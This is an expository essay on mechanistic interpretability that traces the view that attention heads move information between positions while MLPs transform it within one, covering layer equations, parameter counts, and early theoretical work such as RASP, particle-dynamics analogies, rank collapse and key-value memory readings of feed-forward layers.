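# Origins of the view that attention moves information and MLPs transform it

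## The transformer layer and the four claims inside the slogan

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns a sequence of text fragments into a prediction. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and almost every large language model since has been based on it. Its layers contain attention heads, which combine vectors from different positions in the text, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers), which work on one position at a time. Researchers who study how these networks work internally often summarize this arrangement with the slogan "attention moves information and MLPs process it." *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a typical version, in which heads carry relevant information across positions while MLPs compute within a single position.

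The slogan combines four claims, and only one of them follows from the design of the network. Separating them requires looking at what a single layer does.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Most people would finish "Anna forgot her umbrella, so she got" with "wet". A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If it produces one token per word and one for the comma, this text becomes eight tokens, with "umbrella" at position 4 and "got" at position 8. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector of $d$ numbers.

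From there on, every position has its own running vector, the residual stream. In each layer, every attention head and MLP adds its output to that vector. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "got" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If training went well, "wet" has one of the highest probabilities. The model likewise uses the vector at "forgot" to predict what follows "Anna forgot". A head may therefore draw only on its own position and earlier ones, because later positions would reveal the token being predicted. GPT-style models consist entirely of such layers and are called decoder-only.

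Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer, and $\hat{x}_i$ for the same vector after normalisation, a rescaling that uses only the numbers in that vector. With column vectors in place of rows, the layer that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out comes to three lines:

$$A^h_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(W_Q^h \hat{x}_i)^\top (W_K^h \hat{x}_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

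$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, \hat{x}_j$$

$$x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + W_{\text{out}}\, g\left(W_{\text{in}}\, \hat{x}_i^{\text{mid}}\right)$$

The top line gives the attention pattern of head $h$. The dot product of a query vector from position $i$ and a key vector from position $j$ measures how well they match, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The middle line uses the weights to form a sum. If a head at "got" gives "umbrella" a weight of 0.7, it multiplies the vector from position 4 by the matrix $W_O W_V$ and by 0.7, then adds the result to the sum. Separate parts of the head determine where it takes information from (the QK circuit) and what it passes on (the OV circuit). The bottom line is the MLP. One matrix maps the vector to a larger set of numbers, the neurons. A non-linear function $g$ acts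 on each neuron, and a second matrix maps the result back. The two matrices can also be read as the keys and values of a memory.

### Where the parameters sit

In the standard design, the query, key, value and output matrices, each stacked over all heads, are $d \times d$, so attention has $4d^2$ parameters per layer. The MLP usually has $4d$ neurons and two matrices, so it has $8d^2$ parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts $12d^2$ per layer, leaving out small terms such as biases. In the 2017 base model, with $d = 512$ and 2,048 neurons, an attention block has about 1.05 million parameters and an MLP has about 2.10 million.

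Many newer models use a gated MLP with three matrices, but they tend to make it narrower. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) calculates that the MLPs in GPT-2 and Llama 2 both have $8d^2$ parameters per layer, despite their different designs. The textbook figure of two thirds for the MLP's share, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) repeats, is therefore right for the classic layer, but it is too low for most recent models. Grouped-query attention shrinks the attention block by letting several heads share one set of keys and values, and *SARATHI* (2026) puts the MLP's share in such models at over 80% of each layer. For example, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has 52 layers, $d = 6{,}656$, 32 query heads with only 2 key-value heads, and three MLP matrices of 6,656 by 19,968. Its MLPs therefore hold 20.7 billion of the 25.16 billion parameters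 in the layers, or 82%.

These parameter shares are design choices made before training, so they aren't evidence of which component contributes more to the model's output. A parameter count limits how much a component can store, but it doesn't show what the component learned.

### Four claims, three kinds of statement

The position claim is that, within a transformer layer, only attention lets one position's output depend on another position. Any information from "umbrella" that affects the prediction at "got" has to pass through an attention head.

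The transport claim is that heads mainly carry information from one position to another, largely unchanged. On this view, some head brings something to position 8 that still amounts to "umbrella".

The computation claim is that MLPs transform information, which includes recalling stored facts. On this view, an MLP would turn "forgot" plus "umbrella" into "wet".

The further claim of exclusivity is that attention only moves information and MLPs only transform it. In the umbrella example, this would mean that no head helped to get from umbrellas to wetness, and no MLP influenced which words the heads drew on.

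These claims are of different kinds, and overlooking this causes much confusion about the slogan. Some statements about a network are true by definition, because its wiring permits nothing else. Others are identities, which equate two expressions for the same function. For example, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites a head with a fixed attention pattern as $(A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$, where $A$ mixes positions and $W_O W_V$ acts on each vector by itself. Still others are empirical hypotheses about the weights that training produced, so they can be true of one model and false of another.

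Definitions and identities still hold when every weight is replaced with a random number, while hypotheses about what a model has learned generally do not. Elhage and colleagues introduce their identity in a passage that also calls moving information the "fundamental action" of attention heads, and the shift from identity to hypothesis is easy to miss. The identity establishes that a head can mix information across positions. Whether a given trained head does so, and whether $W_O W_V$ leaves the moved information recognisable, depends on the weights.

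### Why the position claim holds

Call the MLP's output at position $i$

$$m_i = W_{\text{out}}\, g\left(W_{\text{in}}\, \hat{x}_i^{\text{mid}}\right).$$

Only one position index appears in this expression. So for every other position $j$,

$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_j^{\text{mid}}} = 0 \qquad (j \neq i).$$

The sum over heads is the only place in the layer where position $j$ enters an equation for position $i$. Normalisation rescales each vector using only that vector's own entries, and the residual additions also stay within one position.

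One thing needs care. The derivative is zero with respect to the vectors that enter the MLP. With respect to the vectors that enter the layer it usually is not, because attention has acted in between:

$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_i^{\text{mid}}} \cdot \frac{\partial x_i^{\text{mid}}}{\partial x_j}.$$

The factor on the right contains only attention terms when $j \neq i$. The MLP at "got" can therefore respond to the umbrella once a head has written information about the umbrella there.

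Two proofs from November 2026 extend the argument to a whole stack of layers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, proved in the proof-checking language Lean 4 that the derivative is zero unless a chain of attention links leads from one position to the other. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, compared two complete runs instead of using derivatives. When "sunscreen" replaces "umbrella", the vectors at all other positions are identical at first. At the first layer where the vector at "got" differs between the runs, the attention output there must differ too, because everything else in that layer receives the same input in both runs. This version is more useful for experiments, which swap whole words.

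The claim that only attention moves information between positions holds by construction, so it holds only for layers built that way. State-space and other recurrent layers also pass information along the sequence, so attention is not the only component that does this in hybrid models; Xu and colleagues treat them separately. Such models are no longer rare. LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a December 2026 count over 138 model cards, lists 23 that combine attention with recurrent or linear-attention layers and another 9 with Mamba-style or similar recurrent blocks. Only 4 still use classic multi-head attention as their main mechanism, but the proof also holds for variants that share keys among heads.

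The position claim can fail inside the MLP in mixture-of-experts models, which replace one MLP with many and use a router to send each token to a few of them. The claim still holds under the usual token-choice scheme, where routing depends only on the token's own vector, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains. Under expert-choice routing, each expert picks its preferred tokens from a batch, so how "got" is processed depends on the other tokens in the batch. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that when experts in a 2-billion-parameter model chose from chunks of 512 tokens, the training loss fell abnormally, and shuffling the tokens beforehand removed the drop. The routing had leaked information about future tokens, so the MLP layer was moving information from later positions to earlier ones,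 which the model is not supposed to do.

### Why the other three do not follow

Finding one set of weights that fits the wiring but makes a claim false is enough to show that the claim does not follow from the wiring.

The transport claim has easy counterexamples. If $W_O W_V$ is zero, a head can place nearly all its weight on "umbrella" and still add nothing at "got". Xu and colleagues proved that no attention pattern, however concentrated, guarantees any influence. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) describes a head that attends only to its own position. Such a head reduces to a linear map of the vector already there, so it transforms that vector but moves nothing between positions. A head that does move information can also change it. For example, its matrix could map "umbrella" to "wet".

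The derivative of a single head's output makes the gap visible. For an earlier position $j < i$, Xu and colleagues obtain

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial \hat{x}_j} = A_{ij}\, W_O \left[ W_V + \frac{(v_j - \bar{v}_i)\, q_i^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_h}} \right],$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $v_j$ the value vector at $j$, and $\bar{v}_i$ the weighted average of all the values the head draws on. The $W_V$ term is the one the slogan describes: the content at $j$ changes, so the delivery changes. The $W_K$ term works differently. A change at "umbrella" alters how well its key matches the query, and thereby how much the head takes from "umbrella" instead of, say, "forgot". That is influence by selection, and "carrying" is a poor word for it.

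The computation claim does not follow, trivially because $W_{\text{out}}$ might be zero, and more deeply because transformers can compute without MLPs. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* that two layers of softmax attention, with linear maps but no MLP, can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded, closed domain to any accuracy. Earlier proofs of this type had relied on the feed-forward layers. But a theorem about what some weights could do is weak evidence about what training finds, and it does not suggest that the MLPs in real models do nothing.

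Exclusivity is the easiest of the three to challenge, because Huben and Morris show that an attention head can act as an MLP neuron. Let $z$ be the neuron's input. The head attends to its own position, with score 0, and to a constant dummy token, with score $-z$. Softmax then puts weight $1/(1+e^{-z})$ on its own position. Multiplying that weight by a value of $z$ gives $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is SiLU, a common choice for the function $g$. An MLP as wide as the one from 2017 would need 2,048 such heads, where the original layer had 8, and the construction uses an unusual mask, so we shouldn't expect training to produce it. Still, "attention does not compute" cannot be a fact about the architecture if attention can do exactly what the MLP does.

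The other half of the exclusivity claim, that MLPs do not route, resembles the position claim but is stronger. An MLP at "umbrella" cannot move information to "got", but it can change the vector at "umbrella". Heads in the next layer compute their keys from that vector, so the MLP may determine whether a later head attends to "umbrella".

### What would count as evidence

Algebraic identities hold for random weights too, so they cannot support any of these three claims. The identities help show which matrices are worth inspecting.

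Inspecting trained weights is a reasonable way to start testing the transport claim. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads appeared to copy to a significant degree, judging by the positive eigenvalues of their matrices. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so this result passes the test above because it reflects training. But it comes from a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues caution that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying in every sense of the word.

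Attention weights on their own are a worse guide. Xu and colleagues studied language model calls in open-source programs that insert pieces of text into a prompt. Attention gave every piece some weight, yet 12–14% of the pieces never reached the output. They also constructed a head that gives a token a weight of about two billionths, although changing that token flips the answer.

Interventions give stronger evidence, because if switching off a head destroys a behaviour that depends on distant text, the behaviour relied on something that head did. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) collects several such results, including one by Gurnee and colleagues, who ablated heads that relay a certain kind of content between positions and selectively disrupted the behaviours that rely on the relay. To show that the content also arrives "largely unchanged", an experimenter would have to compare what left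 one position with what arrived at the other.

Testing the computation claim requires intervening on the MLP. In activation patching, an experimenter copies one component's output from a run that succeeds into a run that fails and measures how much of the gap between the two runs closes. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) applied this to words that the tokenizer splits in two, using 6,254 pairs with the same first token. Patching the MLP output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, while patching the attention output closed 1%. This contrast is partly due to the choice of pairs. Because the first token was shared, the attention outputs were nearly the same in both runs (an average cosine similarity of 0.95), so there was little to transfer. In a companion set of pairs, patching the attention output produced most of the effect. The 53% is therefore the informative result, though it covers only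 one layer and one task.

Controlled training experiments can test where a model stores what it has learned. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trains one-layer models on one set of sequences and then on another. It then builds a hybrid from the MLP at the end of the first period and the attention weights from after the switch. If the attention weights held the original sequences, the hybrid should fail to recall them. Researchers using this design choose in advance what the model has to remember and when it learns it, unlike when they patch a finished model.

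Exclusivity is much harder to support because it is a universal negative. One clear case of a head that computes refutes it for that model, but finding many heads that only move information does not prove it. Training matched models with one component removed or frozen would show whether the other can do its work. But if a model without MLPs still answers "wet", that shows only what heads do when there are no MLPs. Finding out whether they do the same in an ordinary model requires intervening on that model.

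## Early mathematical accounts of the two sublayers, 2017 to 2021

Before anyone looked for circuits in trained models, researchers had divided the transformer layer into a part that works across positions and a part that works within one position. They used the division to count operations, draw an analogy with physics, prove what transformers can represent and design a programming language. Little of this work concerned what trained heads and MLPs do. Several of these researchers also wrote that attention computes or transforms something, which the view that attention moves information and MLPs transform it leaves out.

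### Mixing positions and mixing channels

Vaswani and colleagues called the feed-forward network "position-wise" and described it as two convolutions with kernel size 1. A convolution computes the new vector at each position from a window of $k$ neighbouring positions, so with a window of 1 each new vector depends only on the vector at its own position. The name describes how the network is connected, and apart from an appendix that compares the network to attention over learned parameters, they gave its formula and size but no particular function.

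They did compare costs. Take $n$ positions with $d$ channels each, a channel being one entry of the vector. An ordinary convolution has a separate $d \times d$ matrix for every place in the window, so it needs about $k n d^2$ multiplications. A separable convolution, for which Vaswani and colleagues cite François Chollet's Xception network, divides the work. It combines the $k$ positions within each channel, and then combines the channels within each position:

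$$\underbrace{k\,n\,d}_{\text{across positions}} \;+\; \underbrace{n\,d^2}_{\text{within a position}}$$

If the window covers the whole text, $k = n$ and the total is $n^2 d + n d^2$. Vaswani and colleagues point out that a self-attention layer plus a point-wise feed-forward layer requires the same amount of computation. For the eight-token umbrella sentence with $d = 512$, that is about 33,000 plus 2.1 million multiplications, ignoring constant factors. A full convolution of the same width would need 16.8 million.

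Two layers with equal computational complexity can still do different things. A convolution applies the same weights to every text, whereas an attention head computes its weights from the current text. The convolution also separates positions from channels more cleanly than attention does. The $n^2 d$ for attention covers only the attention pattern and the weighted sum. Multiplying by the query, key, value and output matrices adds about $4 n d^2$ operations, all within single positions. These don't show up in the total because it gives only orders of magnitude and already contains an $n d^2$ from the feed-forward layer, so a reader could easily miss that attention also transforms vectors.

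Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, called the two operations token mixing and channel mixing, and built an image classifier that keeps them strictly apart. It cuts an image into patches and arranges them in a table $X$, with one row per patch and one column per channel. With a hat for normalisation, a layer is

$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1 \hat{X}_{*,i}\big), \qquad Y_{j,*} = U_{j,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3 \hat{U}_{j,*}\big).$$

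The left equation applies an MLP to each column, which mixes patches within one channel, and the right equation applies another MLP to each row, which mixes channels within one patch. Tolstikhin and colleagues note that this is a special convolutional network whose window covers the whole image, so it is closely related to the separable convolution with $k = n$.

After pre-training on 300 million images, the largest MLP-Mixer model reached 87.94% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 88.55% for a comparable vision transformer. A smaller version trained on ImageNet alone scored about 3 points lower than its transformer counterpart. A network can therefore mix information across positions quite well without attention. But MLP-Mixer has no attention heads, so its accuracy is not evidence of what heads do in a transformer.

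Tolstikhin and colleagues stated that in vision transformers, self-attention layers mix both tokens and channels, while MLP blocks mix only channels. They built Mixer to separate the operations that attention combines. Equating attention with token mixing leaves out the channel mixing they described. Mixer also has an MLP that passes information between positions, so a transformer's MLP works on one position at a time because of how the transformer uses it, not because MLPs are limited to that.

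### Tokens as particles

Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, made the same division in the vocabulary of physics. They treated each token's vector as the location of a particle in $d$-dimensional space, and depth in the network as time. Particle $i$ then follows the equation

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F\big(x_i, [x_1, \dots, x_n], t\big) + G(x_i, t).$$

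$F$ is the diffusion term and describes how the other particles affect particle $i$. $G$ is the convection term and describes how the particle would move regardless of the others. A simple way to solve such an equation numerically is Lie–Trotter splitting with Euler's method. It takes a short step of length $\gamma$ using only $F$, followed by a step using only $G$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \gamma F\big(x_i, [x_1, \dots, x_n], t\big), \qquad x_i(t+\gamma) = \tilde{x}_i + \gamma G(\tilde{x}_i, t).$$

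Replacing $\gamma F$ with the attention output and $\gamma G$ with the MLP output gives a transformer layer, including its residual additions.

Lu and colleagues state this as a formal claim, but it is true simply because they define $F$ and $G$ as the two sublayers. It does not show that the steps are small enough for the vectors to follow even a roughly smooth path.

"Moving" also has a different meaning here than in the slogan. A particle moves when its vector changes, and nothing travels from one particle to another. $F$ and $G$ are both velocities, so both sublayers move particles. Lu and colleagues write that attention "transforms the semantics at one position" by attending over the others, and that the feed-forward layer encodes the context there into higher-level representations, so both sublayers transform the representation at a position. The diffusion term $F$ also need not involve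 other particles. In a decoder-only model, a head at "Anna" can attend only to "Anna", so at that position $F$ depends on a single particle.

The analogy led Lu and colleagues to a new design based on Strang–Marchuk splitting, which takes half a step with $G$, a full step with $F$ and another half step with $G$. This scheme's error per step shrinks with $\gamma^3$, compared with $\gamma^2$ for Lie–Trotter. They placed each attention sublayer between two feed-forward sublayers and called the result the Macaron Net. With the same number of parameters, it was more accurate than the transformer on all their translation and pre-training tasks. They wrote only that this was "in a way" consistent with the theory. Their caution is justified because each part of a Macaron layer is still an Euler step, which has an error of order $\gamma^2$. Training also adjusts the weights to make good predictions,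 and there is no underlying equation for the network to solve accurately.

Dutta, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems*, called the correspondence between transformers and particle systems an analogy and used it to save computation. Their model compares queries with keys once, at the start, and then updates the result from layer to layer. It beat the base transformer on English-to-French translation by 1.4 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, with 10% fewer parameters. The analogy has therefore been useful for designing models, but that is not evidence about what the sublayers of an ordinary trained transformer do.

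Many later studies of the particle system left out the MLP. Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026), in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, knew of only two other works that included it in this kind of analysis. In their model, tokens live on a sphere of radius 1 and follow

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij} V x_j + u(x_i, t)\Big),$$

where $V$ is the value matrix, $u$ is the feed-forward layer, and $P_{x_i}$ removes any motion that would take the token off the sphere. At a given depth, $u$ acts as a single external field on all tokens.

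This makes it possible to compare the strengths of attention and the feed-forward field, which Lu and colleagues had not done. The attention term is a weighted average of the vectors $V x_j$, so its length is at most $\lVert V \rVert$, the largest factor by which $V$ stretches any vector. Maranzatto and colleagues proved that a field stronger than $\lVert V \rVert$ can drive almost any starting arrangement of tokens into a small region around a chosen point, whatever the attention matrices are. For weaker fields, there are attention matrices that no feed-forward layer that weak can overcome. In their example, $V$ turns every vector by a right angle. If the tokens gathered at the target, attention would push them sideways at speed 1, and the field would be too weak to hold them. The proof for stronger fields shows that a suitable field exists, using one neuron with an activation function designed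 for the purpose.

Maranzatto and colleagues also compared the strongest push that each feed-forward layer can give with an upper bound on the push from attention in three trained models. The feed-forward value exceeded this bound in several early layers of nanoGPT, and in a few middle layers and again near the end of Pythia-410M. In TinyLlama-1.1B it was small through much of the network but close to the bound in the final layer. These values are maxima over the whole sphere, and real tokens may never come near the points where the maxima occur. The team reports that, in further experiments, the feed-forward layer seemed to affect the dynamics only in small regions. Where it shifts the tokens, it also changes the attention weights between them, so it influences routing indirectly.

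### What happens to attention on its own

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made of attention alone, with no MLPs and no skip connections (another name for the residual additions). They proved that the tokens in such a network quickly become identical. Let $r_l$ be the spread of the tokens after layer $l$, measured as the distance between the matrix of token vectors and the nearest matrix with identical rows. Then

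$$r_{l+1} \le \frac{4 \beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\; r_l^{\,3},$$

where $\beta$ bounds the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of heads and $d_{qk}$ is the length of the query vectors. If the factor in front is 1 and the spread starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then to 0.002, and after three layers to less than a hundred-millionth. A matrix with identical rows has rank one, so the effect is known as rank collapse.

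If all tokens were identical, every position would use the same attention weights and receive the same average. If they are nearly identical, the weights at different positions differ by an amount of order $r^2$. The cube arises because those weights then multiply differences of order $r$. The bound guarantees collapse only when the initial spread is small enough, although Dong and colleagues observed collapse under broader conditions.

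They then put the missing parts back one at a time. Adding MLPs multiplies the factor in front by the most an MLP can stretch the difference between two vectors, so MLPs can slow the collapse. This fits the position claim, because an MLP can magnify a small difference between two positions but can't create one, since identical inputs give identical outputs. Layer normalisation does not help. Skip connections matter most because they let the input bypass every layer.

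Skip connections allow tokens to stay distinct but don't ensure it. The formal result is only that there are weights for which the spread does not shrink, and the example sets all value matrices to zero. Maranzatto and colleagues simulated 100 tokens with random attention matrices, in a system whose small additive updates correspond to skip connections. The tokens gathered together even when the feed-forward field was below the threshold.

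Dong and colleagues also removed the skip connections from three trained models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. The tokens collapsed rapidly, and the MLPs did not seem to help. Dong and colleagues warned against taking this as a description of trained transformers, because the MLPs were receiving inputs very different from those in training. They expected the collapse to be slower after retraining.

The algebra behind the proof bears more directly on the slogan. Dong and colleagues wrote the output of a pure attention network as a sum over paths, each of which goes through one head per layer. Leaving out biases,

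$$X^{L} = \sum_{\text{path}} P_{\text{path}}\, X\, W_{\text{path}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{path}}$ is a product of attention patterns and $W_{\text{path}}$ is a product of value and output matrices, so a path, like a single head, splits into an operation across tokens and an operation on each token. Both matrices belong to attention, so this split differs from the division between attention and MLPs. Elhage and colleagues credit this paper in connection with their path expansion.

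### Contextual mappings and value mappings

Proofs about what transformers can represent give the two sublayers more specific roles. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* that transformers with trainable position encodings can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a closed and bounded domain. This is difficult to prove because a feed-forward layer can produce different outputs for "I" in "I am happy" and "I am Bob" only if the two vectors for "I" already differ.

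Yun and colleagues defined a contextual mapping as a function $q$ that assigns a number to every token in a sequence $L$. The numbers in $q(L)$ must all be distinct, and if $L$ and $L'$ are different sequences, $q(L)$ and $q(L')$ must have no number in common. Each number then identifies both the token and its whole context.

Their construction begins with feed-forward layers that round the input to a grid with spacing $\delta$. Attention layers then compute a contextual mapping on the grid. More feed-forward layers apply the value mapping, which turns each resulting number into the required output. Real transformers alternate the two kinds of sublayer, but long runs of one kind are possible because skip connections let a sublayer with zero weights leave its input unchanged.

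At the level of a single head, attention in this proof does look like routing. Suppose each token is one number $z_j$, and replace softmax with hardmax, which puts all the weight on the highest score. Yun and colleagues give the pair $(j, k)$ the score $z_k (z_j - b)$, where $b$ is a threshold. If $z_j$ is above $b$, the largest $z_k$ has the highest score, and if $z_j$ is below $b$, the smallest one does. The head therefore outputs

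$$\psi(z; b)_j = \begin{cases} \max_k z_k & \text{if } z_j > b, \\ \min_k z_k & \text{if } z_j < b. \end{cases}$$

It selects one value and delivers it unchanged, exactly as the transport claim describes.

But the proof needs pairs of heads. The second head in each pair has a higher threshold $b'$, and its output is subtracted from the first's. The difference is the maximum minus the minimum for tokens between $b$ and $b'$, and zero for all others. Yun and colleagues call this operation a selective shift and apply it to one grid value after another.

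In an example with $\delta = 0.1$, a sequence has two tokens, 0.2 and 0.5. The layer for 0.2 adds ten times the current range to that token, which gives $0.2 + 10 \times 0.3 = 3.2$. The layer for 0.5 then gives $0.5 + 10 \times 2.7 = 27.5$. A last attention layer adds 1,000 times the maximum to both tokens, giving 27,503.2 and 27,527.5. If the second token had been 0.6 instead of 0.5, the first would have become 36,604.2.

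Attention in this proof therefore does more than route information. Individual heads carry values, but the attention layers as a whole test thresholds, subtract, rescale and build a code for the entire sequence. Yun and colleagues write that self-attention layers "compute" contextual maps. The feed-forward layers also help with the routing, because the thresholds work only on inputs that those layers have already rounded.

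This is an existence proof, and the network it constructs is very large. With two channels, three tokens, $\delta = 0.1$ and no position encodings, it uses 101 attention layers and roughly 500,000 feed-forward layers, which amount to a lookup table. Yun and colleagues doubted that real transformers, whose depth is fixed, could implement contextual mappings exactly.

They also experimented on trained models, replacing the attention layers nearest the input of a 12-layer BERT with separable convolutions. Replacing one or two layers improved performance on the tasks they tested, but replacing more hurt it. They suggested that the earliest heads attend broadly to the whole sequence, which a convolution can do with less computation. Input-dependent weights seem to have been useful in the later layers, but the experiment does not show whether the heads used them to carry information or to compute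 with it.

In *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2023) found a much shallower construction. They described a pattern common to proofs in this area, in which attention produces a "context id" for each token and feed-forward networks map the id to an output. They proved that a single softmax head can produce such ids for a finite set of sequences without repeated tokens. One layer of hardmax attention cannot produce them, regardless of how many heads it has.

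This contrast matters for the claim that attention moves information. A hardmax head comes closest to pure routing, since it copies the value of the best match, or averages the values if there is a tie. The softmax head succeeds because it blends all the tokens in proportions that depend on all of them, so the id it produces is a new quantity that no single token held before.

The softmax construction is also far from practical. With ten distinct tokens, the guaranteed gap between two ids contains a factor smaller than $e^{-14{,}000}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent. The value mapping also does not require feed-forward layers, since Hu and colleagues later proved universal approximation without them.

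### A programming language with the division built in

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) came closest to the wording of the slogan in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They designed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, to model computation in a transformer encoder, where every position can attend to every other.

A RASP program works on sequences. Its elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every entry, correspond to the feed-forward sublayers. For operations that involve several positions, the programmer uses `select`, which compares keys with queries and marks the positions that match, and `aggregate`, which averages the values at those positions. To reverse a text, a program selects the mirror position for each position and then aggregates the tokens, so that "abc" becomes "cba". Weiss and colleagues state that only aggregation can combine values from different positions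 or move a value from one position to another.

In RASP, the position claim is a rule of the language. RASP also partly builds in the computation claim, because it allows any elementwise operation. Weiss and colleagues justify this with the theorem that a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function. The division simplifies real attention. In a footnote, they acknowledge that an attention sublayer also performs "some local manipulations" on its input, though without the MLP's powerful hidden layer.

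Even in RASP, attention does more than copy values. The operation `selector_width` counts how many positions a selector has marked. Applied to "hello" with a selector for identical letters, it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Attention can compute this count if a start marker carries the value 1, every other position carries 0, and the head attends equally to the marker and the $w$ matching positions. The head's average is then $1/(w+1)$. For each "l" in "hello" this is 1/3, a value that no position held beforehand, and the feed-forward layer only has to convert it to 2 with an elementwise operation.

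A RASP program shows that a transformer of a certain size should be able to solve a task. Weiss and colleagues tested this by training transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, including reversing, sorting, counting and checking brackets. The best model reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of them and 96% on the other. The predicted sizes were therefore sufficient, but the models may not have learned the programs.

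For counting with a start marker, the trained head's attention pattern closely resembled the program's. For reversal, the head in the upper layer matched the program, but the one below it had apparently learned a different way to compute the length of the text. The trained models differed most from the program on sorting. The program needs two layers and uses attention to fetch the right token, but transformers with one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy, with their attention spread fairly evenly over the text. They seem to have used attention to count how often each symbol occurs, then worked out locally which symbol belongs at each position.

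Weiss and colleagues brought the attention patterns closer to those in the programs by rewarding the resemblance during training. Models trained this way for sorting and two other tasks reached over 99% accuracy, with patterns similar to the intended ones. This shows that a transformer can carry out the programs, but it does not show whether a transformer would learn them without this supervision.

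Weiss and colleagues also used RASP to explain an experiment by Press and colleagues, who had changed the order of the sublayers in language models. Moving feed-forward sublayers towards the input made the models worse. Moving attention towards the input and feed-forward sublayers towards the output made them better, as long as some alternation remained in the middle. In RASP, repeated elementwise operations can do little until an aggregation has brought in information from other positions. This explanation fits the result, but Weiss and colleagues proposed it after the experiment and did not test it against alternatives.

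RASP later brought the division into interpretability research. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so that researchers can test their methods on networks whose workings they already know. The paper presents select and aggregate as the means "to move information between token positions" and says that elementwise operations "roughly correspond" to MLP layers. The language and the compiler impose this division on a compiled network, so finding it there is not evidence that training produces it.

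## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The theoretical work described so far characterized the MLP only loosely, as a function that works on one position at a time and can approximate whatever a proof requires. From 2017 on, several researchers proposed more specifically that the MLP is a memory whose first matrix holds keys and whose second matrix holds values. This idea began as a remark about how closely an MLP resembles attention, so it is awkward support for the view that the two do different jobs.

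### Attention over parameters

The earliest statement is in an appendix to the transformer paper itself, in the preprint's third version, from June 2017. Under the heading "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters", Vaswani and colleagues compared the MLP with simple dot-product attention. With vectors written as rows, and without biases and scaling factors, the two formulas are

$$\operatorname{FFN}(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}(x W_1)\, W_2 \qquad\qquad \operatorname{A}(q, K, V) = \operatorname{softmax}(q K^\top)\, V.$$

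Both compare an input with a set of keys, turn the resulting scores into weights, and add up values in proportion to those weights. Each neuron of the MLP supplies one key and one value. If $k_r$ is the key of neuron $r$ (a column of $W_1$) and $v_r$ its value (a row of $W_2$), then

$$\operatorname{FFN}(x) = \sum_r c_r\, v_r, \qquad c_r = \operatorname{ReLU}(k_r \cdot x).$$

This sum is exact, because it is matrix multiplication written out neuron by neuron. The resemblance to attention is looser. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately, while softmax makes each key's weight depend on the others, because the weights must sum to one. An MLP can therefore return zero when no key matches, whereas attention always returns a weighted average of its values. Attention also computes its keys and values from the text, while an MLP's are fixed parameters.

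Vaswani and colleagues tested the resemblance between MLPs and attention by training translation models in which attention over trainable keys and values replaced every MLP. One version had 8 heads with 1,536 key-value pairs each, and another had 16 heads with 512 pairs each. Both had exactly as many parameters as the MLPs they replaced, about 2.1 million per layer. On the English-to-German development set, the base model scored 25.8 BLEU, the 8-head version 25.5 and the 16-head version 25.9. Both versions took 16 hours to train, compared with 12 for the base model.

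A softmax lookup can therefore replace the MLP with about the same performance, at least in a translation model of this size. The differences are too small to rank the designs with only one score for each. The experiment also does not show that the MLPs in the base model had learned to store anything, since the replacements were different networks, trained separately.

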